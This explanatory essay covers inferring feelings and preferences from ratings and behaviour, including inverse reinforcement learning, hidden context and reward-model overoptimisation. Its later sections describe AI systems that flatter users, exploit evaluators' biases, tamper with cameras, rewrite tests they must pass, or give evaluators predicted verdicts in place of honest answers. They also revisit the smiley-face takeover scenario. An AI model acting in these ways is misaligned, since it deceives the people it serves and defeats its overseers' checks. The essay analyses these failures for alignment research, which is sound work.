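Suppose Ruth rates the phone call 7 out of 10. To use this rating, the developers need to know how she turned her feeling into a number. She might be reporting the feeling plainly, or hiding that the call hurt. Researchers have spent longer studying the closely related problem of inferring what people want from what they do.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

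Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it, so somebody has to decide what earns a reward. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is easy in chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1. It is much less clear how to score a robot cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from somebody's actions and looks for the reward function that would make those actions sensible.

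In the usual set-up, a person in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state. The learner assumes that she acts to maximise her expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It works out how someone with each candidate reward function would behave, and keeps the candidates that best match what the person did.

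Inferring a reward function is harder than copying a person's behaviour, but the reward function can also guide a machine in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The method suits this task because it is fairly safe to assume that people who take quick, flat roads prefer them.

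Even if that assumption holds perfectly, behaviour doesn't reveal the whole reward function. *Lecture notes* on the subject state the limit exactly: in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential", a number $\Phi(s)$ attached to each state. The person gains this number when she enters a state and loses it when she leaves, so the new reward is

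$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over time, the extra terms cancel, except for the one belonging to the state where she started, and she can't change that by acting differently.

For example, suppose Ruth walks to her friend's house every Sunday, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). She may feel the same all the way there. Or being out on the street may have a potential of -5, so she loses 5 points when she steps outside and gets them back when she arrives. She would also get them back if she turned round and went home, so her dread never gives her a reason to do anything differently. A learner that only watched her couldn't tell whether she was calm or miserable on the walk.

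### The man who eats cake every night

In these examples, the learner knows how a person gets from what she wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when it doesn't. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is her reward function. The planner $p$ is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including her foresight, her biases and her weakness of will. Her policy $\pi$, which is what she does in every situation, is therefore

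$$p(R) = \pi$$

They let the learner know $\pi$ perfectly, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

Martin eats a large slice of cake every night. One sensible explanation, with invented numbers, is that the taste is worth 4 points to him, but the cake makes him feel ill overnight, which is worth -6. Eating it is therefore worth -2. Martin's planner gives later harms only half their weight, so at nine o'clock the cake seems to be worth $4 - 3 = 1$, and he eats it.

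But any other reward function fits too. Perhaps Martin wants only to own a lighthouse, and has a planner that makes him eat cake regardless of what he wants. This explanation is absurd, but it predicts his behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove it by choosing a planner that ignores the reward.

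They call three such pairs degenerate. In one, Martin wants nothing, so his reward is 0 for everything. His planner $p_\pi$ outputs his actual policy whatever reward it receives, so $p_\pi(0) = \pi$.

In another explanation, Martin is perfectly rational. The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 point to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A greedy planner $p_g$ always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. That action is always what Martin does, including eating cake at nine o'clock, so $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. This explanation implies that he wanted everything he did, even losing his keys last week.

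The remaining degenerate pair reverses both the reward and the planner. The reward $-R_\pi$ takes a point away for whatever Martin does, and the planner $-p_g$ always picks the action with the lowest reward. Under this pair, he eats the cake because it is what he least wants to do. The two reversals cancel out, so $-p_g(-R_\pi) = \pi$.

One can also reverse the sensible explanation. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of the reward before applying $p$. Then

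$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

This Martin dislikes the taste by 4 points and enjoys being ill by 6, so the cake is worth +2 to him. He still counts later effects at half their size, so the cake seems worth $-4 + 3 = -1$. He eats it because he always picks whatever seems worst.

All five accounts predict that the evening would go the same way, but a machine built to help Martin would act very differently depending on which one it used.

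| Account of Martin | Value of the cake to him | What a helpful machine would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-willed (the sensible pair) | -2 | Help him stop |
| Wants nothing | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Perfectly rational | +1 | Bring him cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational | -1 | Stop him eating cake, and doing anything else he normally does |
| Weak-willed, with both signs reversed | +2 | Bring him cake, so that he feels ill |

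Armstrong and Mindermann borrow another theorem to show how badly a machine could do. Regret is the difference between the best result the machine could have achieved for a person and the result it did achieve. If the machine knows nothing about the reward function, then no matter what it does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Watching Martin doesn't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits his behaviour.

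### Why simpler explanations don't help

The obvious response is to dismiss the lighthouse story as silly and have the learner prefer simpler explanations. Scientists and machine learning programs usually use this principle, Occam's razor, to choose between theories that fit the same data.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a pair $(p,R)$ can get the policy by applying $p$ to $R$, which takes one short instruction. So a pair that fits can't be much shorter than the policy itself. But the degenerate pairs are hardly longer than the policy, because a program can build each of them from $\pi$ with a line or two of code. For some small constant $c$,

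$$K(p,R) \ge K(\pi) - c \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations there are.

The sensible pair seems to need more information, because it has to specify which of Martin's actions are mistakes and how large each one is, for example that he counts tomorrow's illness at a half and not a third. Real biases have many such details. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a full account of human irrationality would contain a huge amount of this information, and that people's behaviour doesn't determine it. But they state this as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a "sensible" pair.

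The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. However long the sensible pair is, its mirror image is only two minus signs longer. This result is more worrying for a learner meant to infer feelings, because it can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person enjoys from what she hates.

Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had a one-letter name, but they would already have to know which pair was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, and find that degenerate pairs still score well.

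Examining a person's brain activity might help more. In one example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and bets that it beats Bob's. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. Someone who could read the steps that led to her bet might find out which she wants, but would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

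In practice, developers avoid the problem by choosing a planner in advance. Both the formula of Jeon and colleagues and RLHF assume that people usually pick what they want and that their errors are random. A learner that assumed this would see Martin choose cake 365 times a year and conclude that he loves both cake and the night that follows.

No simple planner describes people exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how much error a method can tolerate before its conclusions go wrong. It cites experiments in which wrong assumptions about behaviour led to large errors about the reward, though better assumptions reduced them. It also notes that such errors matter less if the goal is only to imitate someone. For example, a robot could copy Martin's technique with a cake knife without knowing what he values.

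A learner with the wrong planner gets no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that such a learner still arrives at a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity to an agent's beliefs about the world. For example, Martin may be strong-willed but think that his bad nights come from the coffee, in which case he needs information rather than help with self-control.

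### Extending the argument to reports

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are about behaviour in general and don't mention feelings. But their structure carries over to testimony if we put a feeling $f$ in place of the reward, and the reporting function $g$ in place of the planner:

$$g(f) = \text{report}$$

Ruth's 7 out of 10 then fits at least three accounts of the phone call.

| How the call felt | How Ruth reports feelings | Her answer |
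| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Plainly | 7 |
| 4 | She adds 3, so as not to seem ungrateful for the apology | 7 |
| 9 | She takes off 2, because she feels silly for having dreaded it | 7 |

If the call felt like a 4, Ruth may still be hurt and a good friend would ask about it, but if it felt like a 9, asking whether she is really all right would be tiresome.

Collecting more answers doesn't solve this. Twenty ratings that are each 3 points too high look exactly like twenty accurate ratings from a happier woman. The cake example's stranger explanations also have counterparts here. Ruth might feel nothing and recite polite numbers. Or she might feel the reverse of what she reports, so that $g(f) = 10 - f$ and she reports 7 when her feeling is a 3. Nobody would believe this about Ruth, but her ratings alone don't rule it out.

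Testimony is a little easier to interpret than behaviour in one respect, because the simplest account of it, that people mean what they say, is roughly true of many people. The equivalent account of Martin's behaviour was that everything he did was perfectly rational, which is true of no one. But a learner that prefers simple accounts would take everybody at face value, including people who say they are fine no matter how they feel.

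The same feeling can also produce different answers, because Ruth's answer depends on who is asking as well as on what she feels. If she tells the chatbot 7 and her sister 4, the learner can infer that she isn't being equally frank with both, but not which answer to believe. She might be keeping up appearances with the chatbot or looking for sympathy from her sister.

### Whether shared psychology fills the gap

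People work out each other's preferences every day. Martin's wife hears him groan in the morning and knows that he wishes he hadn't eaten the cake, and their neighbours would agree with her. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Their theorems also apply to human observers, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that can't have come from observation.

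One could reply that this problem matters little in practice, because human minds are similar and a learner only needs to be told what they are like. Ruth's sister knows that she herself sounds more cheerful than she feels when she says "fine", and she reasonably supposes that Ruth does too.

The reply is right that a learner with the correct assumptions could make progress. The online post *Normative assumptions* suggests taking these assumptions from what people say, for instance by assuming that their statements of regret are accurate. If Martin says every morning that he regrets eating the cake, this assumption favours the weak-willed account over the perfectly rational one. Without it, his words are just more behaviour, which the perfectly rational account can also explain. On that account, he eats the cake because he wants to, and then says he regrets it because he wants to say so.

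A machine has no human mind to generalise from, but it may be able to learn the assumptions from text. Novels and advice columns are full of sentences like "She said she was fine, but she hadn't slept." A language model that predicts such text well has to learn when readers would doubt an answer. In the tests by Lv and colleagues, scores for hidden feelings were weak but still far better than guessing among 62 labels.

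Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems allow for a model that predicts what people would say about Martin. But they imply that the model can't get from "people would say he regrets it" to "he regrets it" by observation alone, because what people say about Martin is also behaviour. Developers have to add the rule that the learner should trust such judgements, which they can write in a sentence. That short assumption and a great deal of text might be enough for many ordinary cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a learner with minimal assumptions could infer the rest from data.

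The rule still has to specify whose judgements count. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A learner trained mostly on American text would probably pick up American assumptions about when a person is being polite.

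Shared assumptions are also least useful for unusual people. Suppose Ruth grew up in a family where nobody complained, and a 7 is her way of asking for help. Most readers would take the 7 at face value, and so would a learner that had absorbed their assumptions. Her sister, who grew up in the same house, would know better.

Researchers have also tried to learn from data how people plan, separately, before inferring what they want. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties. Doing the same for feelings would mean first learning each person's reporting function, which would require some cases where that person's feelings were already known.

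### Hidden context

Even if everyone reported their preferences plainly, developers would still face ambiguity when they combined reports from different people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who is answering, what day it is, or which instructions an evaluator was following.

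Here is an example with invented numbers. After a quarrel, users see one reply that agrees with them and another that is candid about their part in the quarrel. For 25% of users, the agreeing reply leaves their mood 40 points higher than the candid one would. For the other 75%, it leaves their mood 10 points lower, perhaps because they find it patronising. All users click on the reply that leaves them in the better mood.

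Candour wins 75% of the comparisons, or three to one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward that is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher for candour. But the average effect of agreement on mood is

$$0.25 \times 40 - 0.75 \times 10 = +2.5$$

so a system that averaged mood scores would choose agreement.

Changing the 40 to 20 makes the average effect $5 - 7.5 = -2.5$, so candour is now better on both measures. But the clicks stay the same, because the same users still prefer the same replies. No method that uses only the clicks could tell these two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, a learning method can't always recover which option is better on average.

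They also prove what standard preference learning does instead. If developers compare every pair of replies equally often, the reward model ranks them by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b)$$

This is the average probability that people prefer reply $a$ to the replies in the set $A$. It measures how often people prefer a reply, but not how strongly. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who can't afford college without the money.

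Hidden context doesn't always cause trouble. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, as when evaluators are a bit careless, preference learning usually ranks the replies in the same order as their averages. The ranking goes wrong when the context affects some replies more than others. This is likely in emotional support, because the same words can comfort one person and insult another.

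Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem. It requires mood scores, and Bond and Lang's objections to comparing the happiness of different groups apply to those scores too. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. In the example, averaging would give 75% of users a reply that makes them feel worse.

It would be better to tell the two groups of users apart. If the chatbot agreed with the 25% and was candid with the rest, the average mood would be 10 points higher than if it were candid with everyone. To do this, it needs some sign of which group a user is in, such as what they said earlier in the conversation. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each reply a range of scores instead of one, which can alert developers that people disagree. But by their theorem, the method can't reliably recover the averages from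 comparisons.

Their analysis also shows that people may have a reason to misreport. Under the Borda count, a voter can sometimes help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival lower than she really places it. Averaging has a similar weakness. If agreement really improves the minority's mood by only 15 points, candour is better on average, but the minority can make agreement come out ahead by reporting 40. The reporting function can therefore change once people know what a system does with their reports.

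### Predicting the label or tracking the feeling

A model might work out a person's feeling from their report and still not reveal what it had worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the developers' camera will show after any plan, and the developers approve plans that seem to end with the diamond in place. Some of these plans might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

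If the system predicted what a hacked camera would show, something inside it presumably represents the hack. The developers want to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator reports what the model represents about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

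If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it also predicts their mistakes.

The same thing can happen when people label feelings. Suppose readers label the feeling in each of a thousand messages. One program outputs the feeling the writer had, and another outputs the label a reader would choose. If the readers were right about every message, both programs score 100%, and nothing in the data favours either. If the readers missed the shame in 50 messages, the first program scores 95% and the second still scores 100%. Training would then favour the second program, which misses the shame whenever a reader would.

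Someone could in principle open the vault and check for the diamond, but no one can check Ruth's shame that way. If the developers asked Ruth instead of a reader, they would remove the reader's mistakes, but the program could then score perfectly by predicting what Ruth would say.

This also assumes that the model represents Ruth's feeling separately from what people would say about it. Some evidence suggests that models can do this. In Sofroniew and colleagues' Tylenol experiment, the "terrified" vector responded to the dose even though the user sounded happy. But a reader who knew about overdoses would also have been alarmed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vector tracked the user's situation or a well-informed reader's reaction to it.

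A thought experiment shows what happens if the model has no such representation. An engineer builds a device only to please its owner. When the owner asks whether Sam, someone he knows, is happy, the device replies that Sam is very happy, because that answer will please him most. A lie detector wouldn't help, because it detects conflicts between what a speaker believes and what he says, and the device may contain no information about Sam at all.

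A device that keeps getting Sam wrong will annoy its owner only if the owner can find out, for instance because he has lunch with Sam on Fridays. To avoid annoying the owner, the device may need to learn whatever Sam shows at lunch, but it doesn't need to learn about a sadness that Sam hides from him. A chatbot trained on its users' approval is in a similar position when Ruth asks whether her friend has forgiven her, because she can correct a wrong answer only if she can find out that it is wrong.

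*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later turned the argument about labels into theorems. It defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable, and uses causal diagrams to represent what the AI and its evaluator can each observe. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, then every AI that does as well as possible by the evaluator's feedback is dishonest, because it predicts the evaluator's verdict instead. Habitually taking "I'm fine" at face value would be one such mistake.

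Perfect feedback isn't enough either. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce an AI that predicts the evaluator. This theorem covers methods that treat all AIs that perform equally well in training as equally good. It shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is, and real training methods may well favour some of these AIs over others. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also use evidence from inside the model. Their result is about behaviour, so it doesn't rule this out.

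Another proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, starts from two situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. An equivalent for feelings would be two women who both type "I'm fine", one content and the other grieving. The proposal could help if the model had evidence that the labeller lacked, such as each woman's earlier messages, but with only the words "I'm fine" it would have no basis for different answers.

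*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. It proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. For this to work with feelings, the model would have to extrapolate from readers who understand Ruth fairly well to one who understands her completely, and its training could not include any examples from a reader with complete understanding.

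Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the people who question it divide the world into the same variables. This is reasonable for a diamond, which is either in the vault or not. Feelings are harder to divide. Ruth might call her state "hurt" where her sister would say "angry", and a model might group both with something that neither of them has a word for. It would then be unclear how the model could honestly answer "Is Ruth hurt?", even if it predicted everything she went on to say and do.

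## What happens when a sign of happiness becomes the goal

A system that only describes Ruth's feelings gives wrong answers when it mistakes the signs of a feeling for the feeling itself. A system whose goal is to make her happy would act on the same mistake. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this risk in the 2000s, before developers trained chatbots on human feedback.

### Hibbard's proposal

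In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about 100 years, and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He preferred to give them emotions, above all an unconditional love for all humans, rather than control them with laws, because laws are ambiguous and a very clever machine could look for loopholes.

Developers would start with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their motive. The more intelligent machines would receive positive reinforcement for their actions when people were happy and negative reinforcement when people were unhappy. They would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth.

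The design resembles RLHF, with the recogniser in place of the reward model and smiles in place of clicks, though people can smile without being happy. Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted it to value people as a mother values her children, caring about each one and giving attention where it is needed.

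### The galaxy of smiling faces

Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this proposal as an example of failure in a draft book chapter. Hibbard (2006) quotes the passage in *Reply to AIRisk*. Yudkowsky asks whether the recogniser would class a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling human face and, if so, whether a superintelligence with that motive would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

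In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky compares this to a story about the US Army that he admits may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did perfectly on photographs they had held back, but no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds.

One can set the argument out like this:

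1. Developers train a system to recognise happiness from examples, and make it the system's goal to produce whatever it recognises as happiness.
2. Many rules fit the examples, and the rule the system learns also counts some things that aren't happy people, such as tiny pictures of smiling faces.
3. The system keeps this goal even if it understands that the developers meant something else.
4. It becomes powerful enough to make these things in huge numbers, and they are easier to make than happy people.
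5. So it fills space with them instead of making people happy.

### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard rejected premise 2. In a 2006 email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, he wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any human and that tiny pictures wouldn't fool. He later added that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradict each other, because they describe a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a picture from a person.

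*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats Hibbard's reply that a machine which reduced happiness to a number of smileys would hardly seem intelligent. That depends on what "intelligent" means. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use the word to mean the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, whatever the goals are. By that definition, an extremely intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal.

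Hibbard also replied that he had changed the design. By 2004 he no longer wanted developers to fix the recogniser in advance. Instead, one part of the machine would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and would treat people's agreement as confirmation that it was right. Another part would learn how to act, with that happiness as its reward. If the machine began to count drawings as happy, people would object and it would correct itself.

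### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human face. In an emailed reply in June 2006, he distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as the developers would like. A program can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels. But nothing in a photograph marks it as a good example of happiness, so the program has to get that information from somewhere else.

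Examples supply little of this information. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take $2^{65{,}536}$ forms, and each labelled example gives the right answer for only one of them. The program's answers for the rest depend on how it generalises. If the army had wanted a cloud detector, the same photographs could have produced a program that found tanks, and the researchers would have thought that program just as stupid.

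Yudkowsky didn't think continued learning would help. A machine that sought people's agreement might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing, and make those instead.

*Magical Categories* also considers a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile and start making copies of those faces. It might do this even if it knew the people were miserable, because its goal was always to produce smiles, and knowing what people feel wouldn't make it care.

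### Which premises have weakened

Premise 2 is weaker than it was in 2006. The tests of GPT-4o and Claude suggest that language models learn emotion concepts quite similar to people's. A current chatbot would almost certainly say that a molecular drawing of a smile isn't happy. Hibbard was right that a capable system could learn the concept far better than a crude smile detector could.

The success of language models doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that computing power alone couldn't solve the problem. Larger models did help, but they also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains much of the information that a few labelled photographs leave out.

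A reward model may well contain a good concept of happiness, but its score still depends on people's choices. If upset users click on flattery, the score will favour flattery, even when the model accurately represents the difference between flattery and happiness. This is premise 3, and better concepts do not weaken it.

Developers could instead ask a language model whether each reply would make Ruth happier, and use its answer as the reward. This is a modern version of Hibbard's recogniser, and it would probably work much better than counting smiles. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that a system trained on another model's judgements inherits that model's blind spots, and can learn to produce whatever that model favours.

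Today's chatbots also differ from Hibbard's machine in that a high score need not be their goal. The reward model's score shapes a chatbot during training, but the chatbot can pick up habits that score well without aiming for the score, and it may simply keep them when training stops. Premise 3 applies most clearly to a system that searches for whatever its recogniser scores highest, as Hibbard's would.

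As for premise 4, nobody has built a machine that could cover a galaxy with anything. But a less powerful system can still find things that its recogniser overrates if it searches through enough options.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A worked example shows how much is lost in a fairly mild case.

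Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 replies to Ruth, and a program sends her the one with the highest score. Let $V$ be how much good a reply would do her and $X$ the error in its score. The score is the proxy

$$U = V + X$$

$V$ and $X$ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the program could measure $V$, it would pick a reply worth 3.24 on average, the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from this curve.

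It sees only $U$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. The highest score is therefore about $3.24 \times 1.41 = 4.58$ on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a score is real value:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{u}{2}$$

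The reply that Ruth receives is worth about 2.29, half its score. The same calculation works for other numbers of drafts.

| Drafts | Value if picked by value | Value if picked by score | Score of the picked reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 4.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 6.88 |

As the program gets more replies to choose from, the score becomes more inflated, but Ruth still gets a better reply. If all errors were like this, developers could optimise as hard as they liked, and the only problem would be that the gain was smaller than they expected.

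#### When the gain disappears

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that extreme errors are not very rare. Suppose $V$ is the same as before, but the chance that an error exceeds $x$ is $1/x$ for any $x$ above 1. Among 1,000 drafts, the largest error will typically be around 1,000 and the next largest about half that. Real value varies by only a few points, so the program almost always picks the draft with the largest error, and that draft's value is typically no better than average.

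*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and the tail of $X$ is sufficiently heavier than that of $V$, expected $V$ falls back to its average as the required score rises. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart. If the tails are light enough and $V$ has no upper limit, expected $V$ instead grows without limit.

The penalty in RLHF for drifting away from the original policy doesn't reliably prevent this. If the reward model overrates a garbled reply by a million points, a chatbot that produces it once in 100,000 conversations raises its average score by 10 without making anyone better off. Its behaviour has hardly changed, so the penalty stays small unless the original policy was extremely unlikely to produce that reply.

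Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those two small models, though one of the tests on random text was ambiguous.

Their reassuring theorems also assume that error and value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think this seems false in practice. The assumption is especially doubtful for feelings. If Ruth overrates flattery and flattery also feeds her anger, the replies with the largest errors do her the most harm. Picking the highest-scoring reply could then leave her worse off than picking at random, even without extreme errors.

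### Measuring over-optimisation

Testing this in practice requires knowing the true value of each reply, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and optimised replies to score highly on the smaller models. They then scored the results with the gold model.

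The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance between the new policy and the old one. When they picked the best of $n$ replies, this curve fitted well:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets. In both cases, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. When picking the best of several replies, the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ give a gold score that peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 replies. With 60,000 replies the score is 1.16, so in this example the extra optimisation loses only a small part of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

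Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the fall, because under such errors the value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Tiny smiling faces would be an extreme case of the same failure.

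Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model as the policy changes, which is roughly what Hibbard proposed in 2004. Under simplifying assumptions, doing this $k$ times during reinforcement learning adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. That supports Hibbard's reply, but only if the fresh labels remain trustworthy, which they don't in Yudkowsky's example of the chirping speakers.

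The gold model's score was also correct by definition in these experiments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. For Ruth, that mismatch includes everything that can go wrong between her feeling and her click, so replies could stop helping her well before a gold model's score began to fall.

### What later work has changed

Later researchers found the same pattern in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing this pattern in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for the length of replies didn't remove the problem.

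Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move from the original, measured by KL, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

When $K$ is less than $\log M$, letting the policy move further helps. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to support more gain, and further optimisation risks making things worse. Picking the best of $n$ replies uses a KL of about $\log n$, so as a rough guide, with ten times as many comparisons, the policy can choose among ten times as many replies.

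They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gold scores far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ did, but with the smallest reward models it was hardly distinguishable from $\log M$. If the rule is right, more data helps very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 1.4. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, and left tests with human preferences to future work.

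Aouad and colleagues cite studies up to 2025 in which researchers reduced over-optimisation by combining several reward models or by treating uncertain scores pessimistically. These methods could help when one reward model happens to overrate a reply, but they would not help much if every reward model had learned from users who like flattery, because all the models would make the same mistake.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Wang and colleagues now describe systems that exploit their evaluators' biases, and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. Extrapolating the 2022 curves to such systems would be unwise.

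*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is closer to Yudkowsky's original worry. As Aouad and colleagues describe it, the paper models an agent that pursues an objective over a very large space of outcomes and finds that the result is catastrophic with high probability. This gives premise 4 some mathematical support, but only for an agent that can choose among so many outcomes.

### If the goal were real pleasure

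All these failures come from a gap between the sign and the feeling. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a case without that gap, in which an unstoppably powerful genie enforces any moral theory exactly as people state it. If they tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible.

A machine that had to please existing humans might instead change their brains. Muehlhauser and Helm cite research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain areas add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The machine could make Ruth's brain add as much gloss as possible to the experience of lying still on the ground. She would never ring her friend again, but if someone asked her how she felt, she would truthfully say 10 out of 10.

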